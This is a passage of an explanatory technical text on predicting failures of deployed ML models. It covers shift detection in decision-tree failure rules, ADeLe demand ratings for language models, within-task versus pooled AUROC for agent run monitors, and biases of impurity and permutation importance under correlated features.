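The operator measures a rule's failure rate on past cases, even if those cases were kept out of the search for rules. After deployment, the overall failure rate can rise for two reasons. More of the cases can fall in leaves with high failure rates, for example when a wet winter puts more answers in the rainy leaves. The failure rate inside a leaf can also rise, for example when a city installs signs in a new design that the model often misreads. The old rules still work in the wet winter, but they may miss most of the failures that the new signs cause.

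### Telling a wet winter from a new sign

The overall failure rate is the average of the leaves' failure rates, weighted by each leaf's share of cases. The table shows this calculation for the sign reader's three-leaf tree after two invented changes, each of which raises the overall rate from 2% to 3.4%. The operator raises an alarm only in the dark, rainy leaf.

| | Original log | Wet winter | New signs |
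|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers, rainy and dark | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Share of answers, rainy and light | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| Share of answers, drier | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Failure rate, rainy and dark | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Failure rate, rainy and light | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Failure rate, drier | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Overall failure rate | 2.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Average rate the tree predicts | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
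| Recall of the alarm | 30% | 53% | 18% |
| AUROC of the tree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

In the wet winter, alarms become three times as common, but 30% of them still correctly predict a failure. Monitoring the rain sensor will reveal the change. With the new signs, rain and darkness are as common as before, so monitoring the features shows nothing unusual. The tree still predicts an average failure rate of 2%, but the alarm's recall falls from 30% to 18%.

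*ShapShift* (2026) explains changes like the wet winter by dividing the change in a tree's average prediction among its splits. This is possible because the average depends only on how often cases satisfy the condition at each split. In the example, rain went from 10% to 20% of answers, and darkness from 20% to 30% of the rainy ones. The method uses Shapley values, which average the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could happen. By this measure, more rain accounts for about 1.0 of the extra 1.4 percentage points, and more darkness during rain accounts for about 0.4. In the case of the new signs, there would be no change to divide, because the tree's predictions stay the same.

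A simple check can miss even a change in the mix of cases. According to *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022), the standard way to analyse a shift in tabular data is to compare each feature's average before and after. Suppose 10% of answers still involve rain and 30% still involve darkness, but the two coincide more often, so the dark, rainy leaf grows from 2% to 6% of answers. Both averages stay the same, yet the overall failure rate rises to 3%. Counting the cases in each leaf would reveal the change.

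Monitoring's ability to detect a change also depends on which features the operator records. The drier leaf in the original log included 270 answers given with a dirty lens, which failed far more often than the rest. If mud raised that number to about 1,300, the leaf's failure rate would rise to 2.7%, the same as with the new signs. An operator who records lens dirt would see the increase in dirty lenses. Without that record, the operator would have to check some answers to notice the rise in failures, and it would still be unexplained.

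Detecting a change in a leaf's failure rate requires new labels. People already check the flagged answers, so they should soon notice if the dark, rainy leaf gets worse. But nobody routinely checks the unflagged answers, where the new signs raise the failure rate. Checking a random sample of them can reveal the rise, but the sample has to be fairly large. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alert, a check of 200 answers from drier conditions would detect the rise from 1.1% to 2.7% less than half the time. A check of 1,000 would detect it over 95% of the time.

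With enough new labels, another tree can find where the failure rate changed. For each newly checked answer, the operator takes the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), subtracts the old failure rate of the answer's leaf in the original tree, and grows a regression tree on the differences. The old rate still holds where the differences average zero. If the log records the district, the new tree might split off the district with new signs, where the average would be well above zero. Like the original tree, the new one needs checking on held-out cases.

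*Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) presents a method for growing trees that perform as well as possible under the worst-case shift in their training data. Such a tree may keep working through an unnoticed change, but the operator would still need new labels to measure the current failure rate.

### Rating what a question demands

Rain and darkness are obvious things to record for a camera, but it is less clear which features of a question would still predict a language model's failures on an unfamiliar task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* proposes a set of such features and presents a collection of rated questions called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

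Each question gets a rating on 18 scales from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the social sciences. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Ten easy sums in one question, for example, are harder to get entirely right than one, though they need no more mathematical skill. A nineteenth feature, "unguessability", runs from 0 to 100 and is lower for multiple-choice questions than for open-ended ones.

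In one classic puzzle, the solver must predict where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. This puzzle might have a level of 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o assigns the ratings using a written description of each level, with examples.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes a more exact meaning for the levels. It estimates the share *p* of the world's population that would answer a question correctly and sets the question's level at minus the logarithm of *p*. With base-10 logarithms, a level of 3 would mean that one person in 1,000 would answer correctly.

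ADeLe contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave them to 15 language models, whose accuracy ranged from 10% to 84%. For each model, they trained a random forest to predict from the 19 features whether an answer would be right. (Predicting success instead of failure makes no difference to AUROC.)

They compared this forest with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One was another random forest, trained on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words. The other was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model they fine-tuned to predict success.

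The researchers measured calibration with *expected calibration error*, which groups cases by predicted probability and averages the gap between the predicted and actual success rates. An error of 0.01 means the predictions are off by one percentage point on average. This measure complements AUROC, because a predictor that gave every question the model's average accuracy would be well calibrated on familiar questions but have an AUROC of 0.5.

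The familiar-task test used new questions from tasks in the training data. The other tests held out whole tasks or whole benchmarks. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Test | Demand ratings, AUROC | Embeddings, AUROC | Fine-tuned model, AUROC | Demand ratings, calibration error | Embeddings, calibration error | Fine-tuned model, calibration error |
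|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did. On new material they outperformed the model, most of all in calibration. An operator with an alarm threshold of 10% could tolerate probabilities that are off by 4 percentage points, but an error of 12 points would make the threshold almost meaningless.

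The embedding forest did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the text-based predictors overfitted to misleading features. The test design may also have contributed. Holding out an easy benchmark leaves harder ones to train on, so a predictor with little information will overestimate the failure rate on the easy one, and likewise underestimate it on a hard one. If the test then ranks questions from all the benchmarks together, such a predictor will score below 0.5.

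The demand ratings also lost accuracy on new benchmarks, especially for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute the drop to the limits of the 20 benchmarks, which cover only some combinations of demands and contain few questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

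These figures may not apply to current models. They come from the 2025 preprint of the study, which later appeared in *Nature*, and all 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. A stronger model would fail on fewer of the same questions, so a forest would have fewer failures to learn from.

The features are readable, but the forest averages many trees, so no single path leads from a question to its warning. The ratings could support a simpler rule. For each scale, the researchers estimate a model's *ability*, which is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability on that scale is 2.

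Flagging a question when any of its demands exceeds the model's ability would be a threshold rule that anyone could check. A demand equal to the model's ability already means about a 50% chance of failure, so an operator who worries about missed failures would set the cut-offs below that ability.

### How many cases a predictor can clear

AUROC doesn't show how many cases an operator can safely leave to the deployed model. Pacchiardi and colleagues measure this with the *predictably valid region*, the share of cases that a predictor can accept while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen limit.

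For the original sign reader, a limit of 1.5% would let the tree accept 98% of answers, rejecting only those in the dark, rainy leaf. A limit of 1.2% would let it accept 90%. With a limit of 1%, it could accept none, because even its best leaf has a failure rate of 1.1%.

The PredictaBoard benchmark includes results for 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. For each model, the researchers trained 12 simple predictors, pairing each of four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with each of three classifiers. On held-out MMLU-Pro questions, most predictors performed close to chance, and only a few reached an AUROC of about 0.7.

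The best combinations of model and predictor had a fairly large valid region when the error limit was 20%. That isn't a demanding limit, since the best model was already right 75% of the time. The region shrank sharply at 10% and almost disappeared below 5%. The researchers also tested the predictors, without retraining them, on 5,761 questions from a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The valid regions were smaller there, and different combinations did best.

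In the ADeLe study, embeddings gave an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks, while broadly similar predictors in PredictaBoard were mostly near chance. This is probably because ADeLe combines 63 tasks of very different difficulty, so a predictor can do well by recognising the task, whereas MMLU-Pro is more uniform. The mix of cases also mattered for the sign reader. The tree's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81 in the wet winter, although it scored every case as before. AUROC values from different collections of cases are therefore hard to compare.

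### Hard tasks and failing runs

Recognising hard tasks is less useful for telling whether a particular attempt is going wrong. This problem is common with *agents*, language models that work through a task in many steps by running code and using other tools, because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Developers have built monitors that watch an attempt, or *run*, and predict whether it will fail, often with a reported AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94.

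*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this accuracy comes from recognising hard tasks. In one example, an agent tried two tasks from Django, a Python framework for building websites, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore what happens during the runs and give each run its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

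There are ten failed and ten successful runs, which make 100 pairs of one failure and one success:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Which run gets the higher risk score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | The failure |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Neither (tie) |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Neither (tie) |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | The success |

With ties counting half, the *pooled* AUROC, computed over all pairs, is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.900. The *within-task* AUROC uses only the 18 pairs from the same task, all of which are ties, so it is 0.500. The predictor identifies the hard task very well but can't help decide which run of the same task to stop. A decision tree whose features describe only the task has the same limitation, because every run of a task lands in the same leaf.

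In general, if *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task,

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × AUROC for pairs from different tasks

In the example, *w* is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of pairs compared different units (a unit is one model working on one task). With *w* at 0.0007, improving a monitor's within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would raise the pooled figure by less than 0.0004. Pooled AUROC therefore gives almost no information about whether a monitor can tell a failing run from a successful one on the same task.

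The largest collection had 80,036 runs on coding tasks by three Llama 3 models. The researchers trained predictors on features of each run so far, such as the length of messages and signs of errors or repetition:

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
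| Only the failure rate of the model on that task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

On 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder, a stronger coding model, within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 even after twenty turns, while pooled AUROC was about 0.66. Other developers' monitors did no better at the start of a run. One of them, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on these tasks before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.50 at that point, because all runs of a task look identical, and between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step. Overall, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks.

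Across 17 models in another collection, weaker agents failed more predictably. Within-task AUROC ranged from 0.83 for the weakest to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, so this is only an association, but it suggests that a monitor developed on an older agent may work less well on its successor.

The researchers also found leakage in one published method, which predicts failure after a fixed fraction of the run, such as the first 25%. A live monitor could not use this checkpoint because nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends. The checkpoint also reveals the run's final length, which is related to failure, though the direction of the relation can change with the comparison. The method scored 0.63 at the 25% checkpoint, but 0.57 at a fixed number of turns that gave it about the same amount of the run to look at.

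These results don't rule out early signs of failure. Within-task AUROC can be calculated only for tasks with both successes and failures, which limits the data. In one collection of repeated runs, the researchers could rule out an early within-task AUROC of 0.554 or higher, but not one of 0.53.

### Choosing tasks and stopping runs

A predictor of task difficulty can help decide which tasks to give an agent, which model to use or when to involve a person. Stopping or restarting a run midway requires a predictor that can distinguish between runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the value of these two kinds of predictor by replaying recorded runs with a limited number of tokens, the small pieces of text developers use to measure a language model's work.

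In one test with 500 tasks and a budget of two million tokens, working through the tasks in turn solved 53. Prioritising the tasks with the highest estimated chance of success per token solved 162. The initial estimates were based on how often another model had solved each task. A policy given the agent's true success rates solved 173.

Stopping unpromising runs was much less useful than prioritising tasks. On 250 tasks attempted by a different model, the researchers used a monitor that made its prediction after five turns. Stopping runs without prioritising tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than prioritising alone, depending on the budget, and no more than working through the tasks in turn. Combining the two solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than prioritising alone, differences small enough to be due to chance. These results came even though the replay favoured the monitor by counting only the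 tokens a stopped run had already used.

The researchers simulated better monitors to find out how accurate one would have to be for stopping runs to help. Stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. When they concentrated the monitor's mistakes on harder tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. In the Qwen3-Coder collection, even a perfect monitor made no difference until the budget reached 25 million tokens. This is probably because prioritising already directs a small budget to tasks that the agent usually solves, leaving few failing runs to stop.

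These thresholds come from replays of particular collections, so they are not general targets. Prioritising would also be harder in practice, because the replay calculated each task's average cost from the complete record, and a new task has no past attempts to average. The researchers' own predictor for unseen coding tasks, based on the task description and the name of the software project, had a pooled AUROC of only about 0.6. They cite another that reached 0.84 on unseen tasks from a well-known coding benchmark, so a task's features can sometimes replace a history of attempts.

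The FailFast–RestartSmart system stops and restarts runs. Its developers report that this saved 15 to 20% of tokens with a 5% false-alarm rate. The system raises no alarms during the first 20 steps, which fits the finding that warnings improve later in a run. Its training compares successful and failed runs of the same task, so it can't rely on task difficulty alone.

### Readable rules, confidence and internal signals

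An operator can use the deployed model's own confidence, such as the probability it gives to its answer, to predict failures instead of learning a rule about inputs. This confidence is available for each case without a log of failures, but only after the model has run. A third option is to train a failure predictor on the model's internal activity.

*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* compares confidence with internal activity in a model that outlines tumours on medical scans. An outline counts as a failure if it overlaps too little with an expert's. The researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity into many separate signals, or "concepts", only a few of which are active at once. They trained a classifier, built from a sequence of small decision trees, to predict failure from 1,536 concepts in each of six layers. When the model failed, fewer concepts were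 active and their activity was weaker.

The researchers developed the detector on prostate MRI scans from three Dutch medical centres, then tested it without retraining on 158 scans from a different dataset. Its AUROC was 0.74, while four measures based on the model's output scored between 0.48 and 0.53, close to chance. But another score in the study, read in the usual way, means that catching 95% of failures would also involve flagging 64% of acceptable outlines. The difference in concept activity between successes and failures also shrank on the new scans, from about 1.8 standard deviations to 1.2.

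The comparison favours the internal signals because their detector learned from labelled failures, whereas the researchers deliberately chose confidence measures that require no training. One of these measures, the maximum probability, had an AUROC of 0.50, perhaps because nearly every scan includes some area where the model is almost certain. A classifier trained on several confidence measures and the same labelled failures would have been a stronger baseline.

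The researchers also corrected flagged outlines by removing the suspect areas, but with confidence measures this often removed acceptable parts. Making those measures substantially better at detecting failures lowered the average overlap with the experts' outlines by 8 to 10 percentage points. The concept-based detector avoided most of this loss because it judges small patches of the image separately.

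People can interpret only some internal signals. Two radiologists agreed with the researchers' labels for a sample of concepts, such as "tumor" and "peripheral zone". But some of the concepts that best predicted failure had no recognisable meaning. An engineer could use these as warnings but would learn little from them about which scans to collect next. The full detector also increased the processing time per image by about 40%.

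The agent study suggests that internal signals are not always better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two agents during the first ten turns of a run. Within-task AUROC averaged about 0.51 for both agents. The activity identified the software project almost perfectly, which helps predict failure across tasks but not between runs of the same task. For one agent, three simple measures of a run's progress gave a higher pooled AUROC than the internal activity. Being unable to distinguish between runs of the same task matters less for the tumour detector, because the model outlines each scan once and a doctor wants to know which scans are difficult.

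The choice of method can depend on how much access a company has to the model. According to the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, methods based on a model's internal parameters or output probabilities aren't always feasible, and many require a lot of computation. A company that uses another firm's model may receive only its answers, but it can still apply a rule about inputs, which doesn't require access to parameters or probabilities.

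The tumour study did not test rules about inputs, such as the type of scanner or the size of the prostate, so it can't show how they compare with the internal signals. In the image-captioning study by Nushi and colleagues, neither the system's own signals nor human judgements were consistently better. A fair test would train all the predictors on the same labelled failures and compare them on scans from a hospital that was not in the training data.

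## Ranking the predictors of failure when inputs are correlated

Engineers with a working failure predictor usually want to know which features matter most, so they can decide what to investigate first or which sensors to keep. A *variable importance* score ranks features by how much a tree or forest relies on them. These scores are quick to compute, but correlated features make them hard to interpret. If rain and fast windscreen wipers carry almost the same information, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them, and different scores divide it differently.

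### Scoring features by impurity and by shuffling

*Impurity importance* adds up the drops in Gini impurity, the measure CART uses to choose splits, over all the splits that use a feature. In a forest of *M* trees, the importance of feature *X*ⱼ is

(1/*M*) Σ *w*ₛΔₛ

The sum covers every split *s* on *X*ⱼ in every tree. Here *w*ₛ is the share of cases that reach the split, and Δₛ is how much the split lowers the impurity of those cases.

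*Permutation importance* measures how much worse a predictor gets when one feature becomes useless. The analyst shuffles the feature's values among the cases, so that each case keeps its outcome and its other features but gets a random value of this one. The importance is the resulting rise in average loss:

*I*(*X*ⱼ) = *E*[*L*(*Y*, *f*(*X* with *X*ⱼ shuffled))] − *E*[*L*(*Y*, *f*(*X*))]

where *f* is the predictor, *Y* is the outcome and *L* is a loss, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, describe how a random forest computes this. The forest grows each tree on a *bootstrap sample*, which it draws from the log at random with replacement. It then tests the tree on the *out-of-bag* cases, the ones missing from that sample, before and after shuffling, and averages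 the difference over all the trees.

The sign reader's three-leaf tree splits on rain and then splits the rainy answers on darkness. Its scores, calculated on the log itself with the Brier score as the loss, are:

| Feature | Impurity importance | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Rain above 2 mm per hour | 0.0014 | 0.0040 |
| Darkness | 0.0020 | 0.0024 |

The two scores rank the features in opposite orders, even though rain and darkness are only weakly related in this log. Impurity importance assigns the second split's entire impurity reduction to darkness, although splitting on darkness first would lower impurity by only 0.00015. Shuffling rain worsens predictions more than shuffling darkness because it also changes which answers reach the darkness split.

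Permutation scores also depend on the choice of loss. If the loss were the share of misclassified answers, both scores would be 0, because every leaf predicts success by majority vote and shuffling an input can't change that prediction. Gregorutti and colleagues note that in classification generally, shuffling raises the misclassification rate only if it changes the predicted class. This seldom happens when failures are rare.

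### How one tree hides a correlated feature

Suppose the sign reader's log also records whether the wipers were running fast. They were for 1,050 answers, of which 101 were failures. Most of these answers came in the rain:

| | Answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rain above 2 mm per hour, fast wipers | 950 | 96 |
| Rain above 2 mm per hour, wipers slow or off | 50 | 4 |
| Drier, fast wipers | 100 | 5 |
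| Drier, wipers slow or off | 8,900 | 95 |

Splitting first on rain lowers impurity by 0.00142, and splitting first on fast wipers lowers it by 0.00136, so CART picks rain. After that, splitting on wipers would lower the tree's impurity by only 0.000004 in the rainy group and 0.00003 in the drier group, and pruning would remove either split. The finished tree doesn't split on wipers, so both of their importance scores are exactly 0, an effect called *masking*.

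A few cases determine which feature masks the other. If three errors logged in rain had been logged in dry weather, with the wiper counts unchanged, the rain split would lower impurity by only 0.00132. CART would then choose wipers, and rain would be missing from the tree instead of wipers. The two first splits agree on 9,850 of the 10,000 answers, so an operator would get nearly the same warnings from either tree, though an engineer reading the rules would get a different explanation from each.

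Gregorutti and colleagues note that a small change in the training data can completely change which features a method selects, and that high correlation makes this worse. This instability affects the choice of features much more than predictive accuracy, so a good score on held-out cases is no evidence that the rule uses the right feature.

CART has a partial remedy, the *surrogate split*. After choosing a split, it searches the other features for conditions that divide the cases in much the same way, and stores the best of them. CART mainly uses surrogates for cases where the chosen feature is missing, but they also reveal features that a split has masked. Splitting on fast wipers matches the rain split on 98.5% of answers. Sending every answer to the larger, drier branch would match it on 90%, so wipers eliminate 85% of the remaining mismatches. The rpart version of CART credits a surrogate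 with that share of the split's impurity drop, so wipers would score 0.85 × 0.00142, or 0.0012, instead of 0.

Surrogates are only a partial remedy because CART chooses them by how well they reproduce a split, not by how well they separate failures from successes. A feature can get credit just because it is correlated with rain. Surrogates also don't appear in the rules, so someone who reads only the path to a leaf won't see them.

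Random forests also reduce masking, because they consider only a random subset of *K* features at each split, so wipers can be used whenever the subset leaves out rain. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) shows that some masking remains whenever *K* is greater than 1, because the forest still chooses stronger features over weaker ones at some splits and never builds certain branches. A relevant feature can then have an importance of 0, like an irrelevant one, and the scores of relevant features depend on how many irrelevant ones are in the data. With *K* = 1, the forest picks each feature at random and masking disappears, but forests usually need a larger *K* to be accurate, so the setting that predicts failures best may give a biased ranking.

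### How correlation lowers importance

Correlation can lower permutation importance even when no feature is masked. Gregorutti and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for *p* equally useful features. Each feature has a variance of 1 and a covariance of *t* with the outcome, and each pair of features has a correlation of *c*. The features and outcome are jointly normal, so the best prediction is a weighted sum of the features, with the same weight *a* for each.

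A feature's covariance with the outcome has two parts. It includes the feature's own contribution, *a*, and an indirect contribution, *ac*, through each of the other *p* − 1 features. So *t* = *a*(1 + (*p* − 1)*c*), which gives *a* = *t*/(1 − *c* + *pc*). Shuffling a feature replaces its value with an independent one, and the difference between the two values has a variance of 2. The rise in squared error is therefore 2*a*², or

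*I* = 2(*t* / (1 − *c* + *pc*))²

With *t* = 0.9, the formula gives:

| Correlation between features | 2 features | 3 features | 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

With two features, importance falls from 1.62 to 0.45 as the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.9, even though each feature is as closely related to the outcome as before. This happens because when one is shuffled, the other still supplies most of the information. Adding more features of the same kind lowers every score further. Two uncorrelated features can both have *t* = 0.9 because *t* is a feature's covariance with the outcome, not its correlation, but this requires the variance of the outcome to be above 1.62.

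A weaker feature can therefore rank above a stronger one. In one of the researchers' simulations, two features each had a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent features each had a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives each of the pair a score of 0.27 and each of the others 0.72. If the analyst removes one of the pair, the other's score rises to 0.98, the highest of all.

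For this reason, Gregorutti and colleagues recommend *recursive feature elimination*, which removes the lowest-ranked feature, trains a new forest, recalculates every score and repeats. In this simulation, one of the pair ranked fifth in the first forest but first after recalculation. In another simulation, with 200 features, the six relevant ones were only slightly correlated. Classifiers limited to two features still had an average error of 4% when the researchers recalculated the ranking at each step and 23% when they did not.

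The formula assumes that the analyst knows the true relationship between features and outcome, but a forest only estimates it. In simulations, the average scores of real forests still followed the formula's curve closely. A bigger obstacle is that most failure logs contain yes-or-no outcomes, and Gregorutti and colleagues say their calculation is hard to adapt to these. For a failure log, the formula indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. It also covers negative correlation, which raises importance instead of lowering it.

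### How a forest can overrate correlated features

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had a weight of 1, and two of those five were correlated. When the correlation was 0, forests ranked all five about equally. At a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order.

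The cause is extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men. Shuffling the wiper setting in the sign reader's log would produce many answers with fast wipers on a dry day, and others with heavy rain and no wipers. A forest is trained on few or no such cases, so its predictions for them come from leaves fitted to other conditions.

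In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on only the first of two correlated features. Where the two features had similar values, as in the training data, the forest's predictions correctly depended on the first feature alone. When the first value was high and the second was low, for example, some trees used a leaf from the high end of the data and others used one from the low end. The average prediction there depended on both features, so shuffling the irrelevant one raised the loss. More data helped when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the forests still overrated the correlated features at 5,000 cases, the largest sample the researchers tried.

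Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, also attribute part of the bias to shuffling, but they add a second cause: as trees grow, they are more likely to split on correlated features. For instance, if rain isn't available at some split, the tree will often split on wipers, even if wipers add nothing to what rain already shows.

The results of Gregorutti and colleagues and of Hooker and Mentch are compatible because the former fix each feature's covariance with the outcome, while the latter fix the features' weights. If two features each have a covariance of 0.9 with the outcome, raising the correlation between them from 0 to 0.9 lowers each feature's weight from 0.9 to 0.47, and its importance falls too. If a feature's weight is instead fixed at 1 and its variance is 1, its true permutation importance is 2 at any correlation, but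 a forest's score can exceed 2 because the forest extrapolates badly.

Both effects can occur in one forest. Two correlated features may score much lower than their individual relationships with failure suggest, but higher than their weights in the true relationship justify. An analyst who sees only the final ranking can't tell which effect was larger.

### Features with many cut points

Impurity importance also has a bias that doesn't depend on correlation. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, report that it favours features with many possible split points. If rainfall has hundreds of possible cuts and a yes-or-no feature has only one, the best rainfall cut is more likely to appear predictive by chance. A frame number, which is different for every image, would have thousands of possible cuts and could get a fairly high importance score from meaningless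 splits.

*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) concludes that forest importance scores are unreliable when features differ in scale or in their number of categories, as features in failure logs nearly always do. Out-of-bag cases don't fully solve the problem, since according to Hooker and Mentch, the 2007 study found that permutation scores from these cases also favoured features with many categories. Nembrini and colleagues developed a corrected impurity score that removes the bias caused by the number of categories and is almost as fast to compute as the uncorrected score.

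This bias can also determine which of two correlated features masks the other. CART picked the 2 mm rain cut from many candidates, while the wiper setting had only one possible cut. Some of rain's narrow lead over wipers could be due to that extra choice.

### Two rules for the same merge conflicts

MMD and MMDFast, the two tools that search directly for failure rules, found rules that differ in this way on the log of Python merge conflicts. MMD's rule flags cases where developers changed files in parallel and removed more than two files. MMDFast's rule flags cases with parallel changes and more than one commit, or with more than 23 lines added. Both rules include parallel changes, but an engineer would also investigate deletions after reading the first and additions after reading the second.

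Eberlein and colleagues explain that MMDFast used lines added because that feature ranked higher than files removed. Its rules could use only the first three of these features:

| Feature | Impurity importance |
|---|---|
| Files changed in parallel | 0.182 |
| Number of commits | 0.070 |
| Lines added | 0.066 |
| Duration | 0.061 |
| Lines removed | 0.061 |
| Files modified | 0.060 |

For Python, parallel changes have a clear lead, but lines added ranks third by less than 0.005. The logs for the other three programming languages have the same top two features, with lines removed third for Java and Ruby and duration third for PHP. Gaps this small are weak evidence that the Python model does worse on additions and the Ruby model on deletions.

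A likely explanation is that these features all partly measure the size of a change, since a large change tends to add lines, remove lines and touch many files. Eberlein and colleagues don't report the correlations, and the two tools also search in different ways, so correlation may not explain all of the disagreement. But MMD's F1 score did not fall much overall when it used only the top three features. That would happen if the discarded features mostly repeated information in the remaining ones, or if they were irrelevant.

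Eberlein and colleagues call commit size and parallel file changes the "primary drivers" of the errors. It is reasonable to conclude from their ranking that size in general is a main predictor of the errors. The ranking is much weaker evidence that any particular measure of size is a main predictor, and it can't show that smaller commits would prevent errors.

The researchers also tried two other importance scores. Permutation importance gave worse results, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave slightly better ones but took too long. Which of several correlated features MMDFast selects hardly matters for its purpose of finding a few features that make good rules, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who reads the rule as a diagnosis.

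### Dropping and grouping the demands of a question

The ADeLe study, which used 19 ratings of each question to predict language models' failures, goes further by checking what happens when features are missing. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports permutation importance averaged over the forests for 15 language models. The six highest-ranked features were:

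- judging what one knows and doesn't know
- unguessability
- knowledge of formal sciences, such as mathematics
- learning and forming abstractions
- logical reasoning
- identifying relevant information

No feature scored below 0.02, which the researchers take to mean that all 19 are relevant to some degree. The ranking was broadly similar to a simpler one based on each feature's correlation with success (rank correlation of 0.72).

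They then trained new forests on different sets of features. These are the average AUROC values, with more weight on the more accurate language models:

| Features | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The top six | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| 11 broader groups | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| All except unguessability, atypicality and volume | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
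| Only unguessability, atypicality and volume | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The last two rows show that a single importance score can be misleading, because a forest can rely heavily on a feature even though a forest without it does almost as well. Unguessability ranked second of 19 features. Together with atypicality (how unusual a question is) and volume (how much work it involves), it predicted failures on familiar tasks fairly well, yet removing all three lowered AUROC by only 0.012. The researchers conclude that other features can compensate for the missing ones.

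The researchers formed the 11 groups by combining related scales, such as the five areas of knowledge, and keeping the highest rating in each group. This reduced accuracy only slightly, and it avoids having to decide how much importance to assign to each of several similar scales.

On new benchmarks, the top six features ranked questions almost as well as all 19, but their calibration error was higher (0.056 against 0.037), so an operator who relies on an alarm threshold has reason to keep all 19. For OpenAI's o1, however, the six features gave a higher AUROC on new benchmarks than all 19 did (0.737 against 0.710), perhaps because the forest using all 19 had learned patterns that didn't carry over. The test slightly favours the six, because the researchers chose them using forests trained on questions from every benchmark, including those they later held out.

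### What each remedy measures

The remedies for correlated features measure different things, so their results can differ without any being wrong. To compare them, take a tree with a single split that can use either rain above 2 mm per hour or fast wipers. On the sign reader's log, the tree splits on rain. All losses below are Brier scores.

| Method | Question | Result for rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | How much does this tree rely on rain? | 0.0014 |
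| Conditional permutation | How much does it rely on information in rain that wipers lack? | 0.00014 |
| Refitting without rain | How much worse would the predictor be if nobody recorded rain? | 0.00003 |
| Refitting without rain or wipers | How much worse would it be if nobody recorded either? | 0.0007 |
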